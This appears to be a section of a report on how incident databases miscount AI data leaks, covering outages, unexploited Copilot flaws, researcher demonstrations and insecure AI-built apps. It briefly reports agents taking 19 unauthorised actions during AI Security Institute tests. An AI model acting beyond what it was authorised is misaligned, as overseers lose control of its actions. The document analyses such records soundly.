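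### Entries that aren't leaks

Some entries describe events in which no data leaked. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) covers a fault that lasted about four hours and caused only inconvenience. The AIID would normally exclude it, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat an outage as an incident just because it affected thousands of people.

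Security flaws cause confusion more often, because news reports often describe what an attacker could do as if somebody had done it. In *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), the OECD's software labelled a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant an incident with "realized harm", although the existence of a flaw that could expose private code doesn't show that an attacker took any.

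The AIID's current rules normally exclude demonstrations by security researchers, but some older entries don't fit those rules. *Incident 1174*, for example, is based on a security company's finding that Microsoft Copilot could return material from GitHub pages that had since become private. A recent entry, *GitHub users*, lists 19 unauthorised actions by agents during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute contained the activity and identified no real-world harm. That entry could help someone studying near misses, but it shouldn't go into a count of leaks.

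Ordinary breaches can also end up in the figures. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) describes apps that people with little technical experience had built with AI tools and left open to the public. Calling this an AI incident is defensible because data was exposed and the tools' default settings may have been partly to blame. But no agent sent the data anywhere, and the usual remedy for such an app is to add a password.

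These errors are easier to correct than missing cases, because a researcher can read the entries and remove the ones that don't belong. Missing leaks may also be a much larger problem. If only 3 of 1,000 leaks become entries, three false entries would double the database's total to six, which is still less than 1% of the real number.
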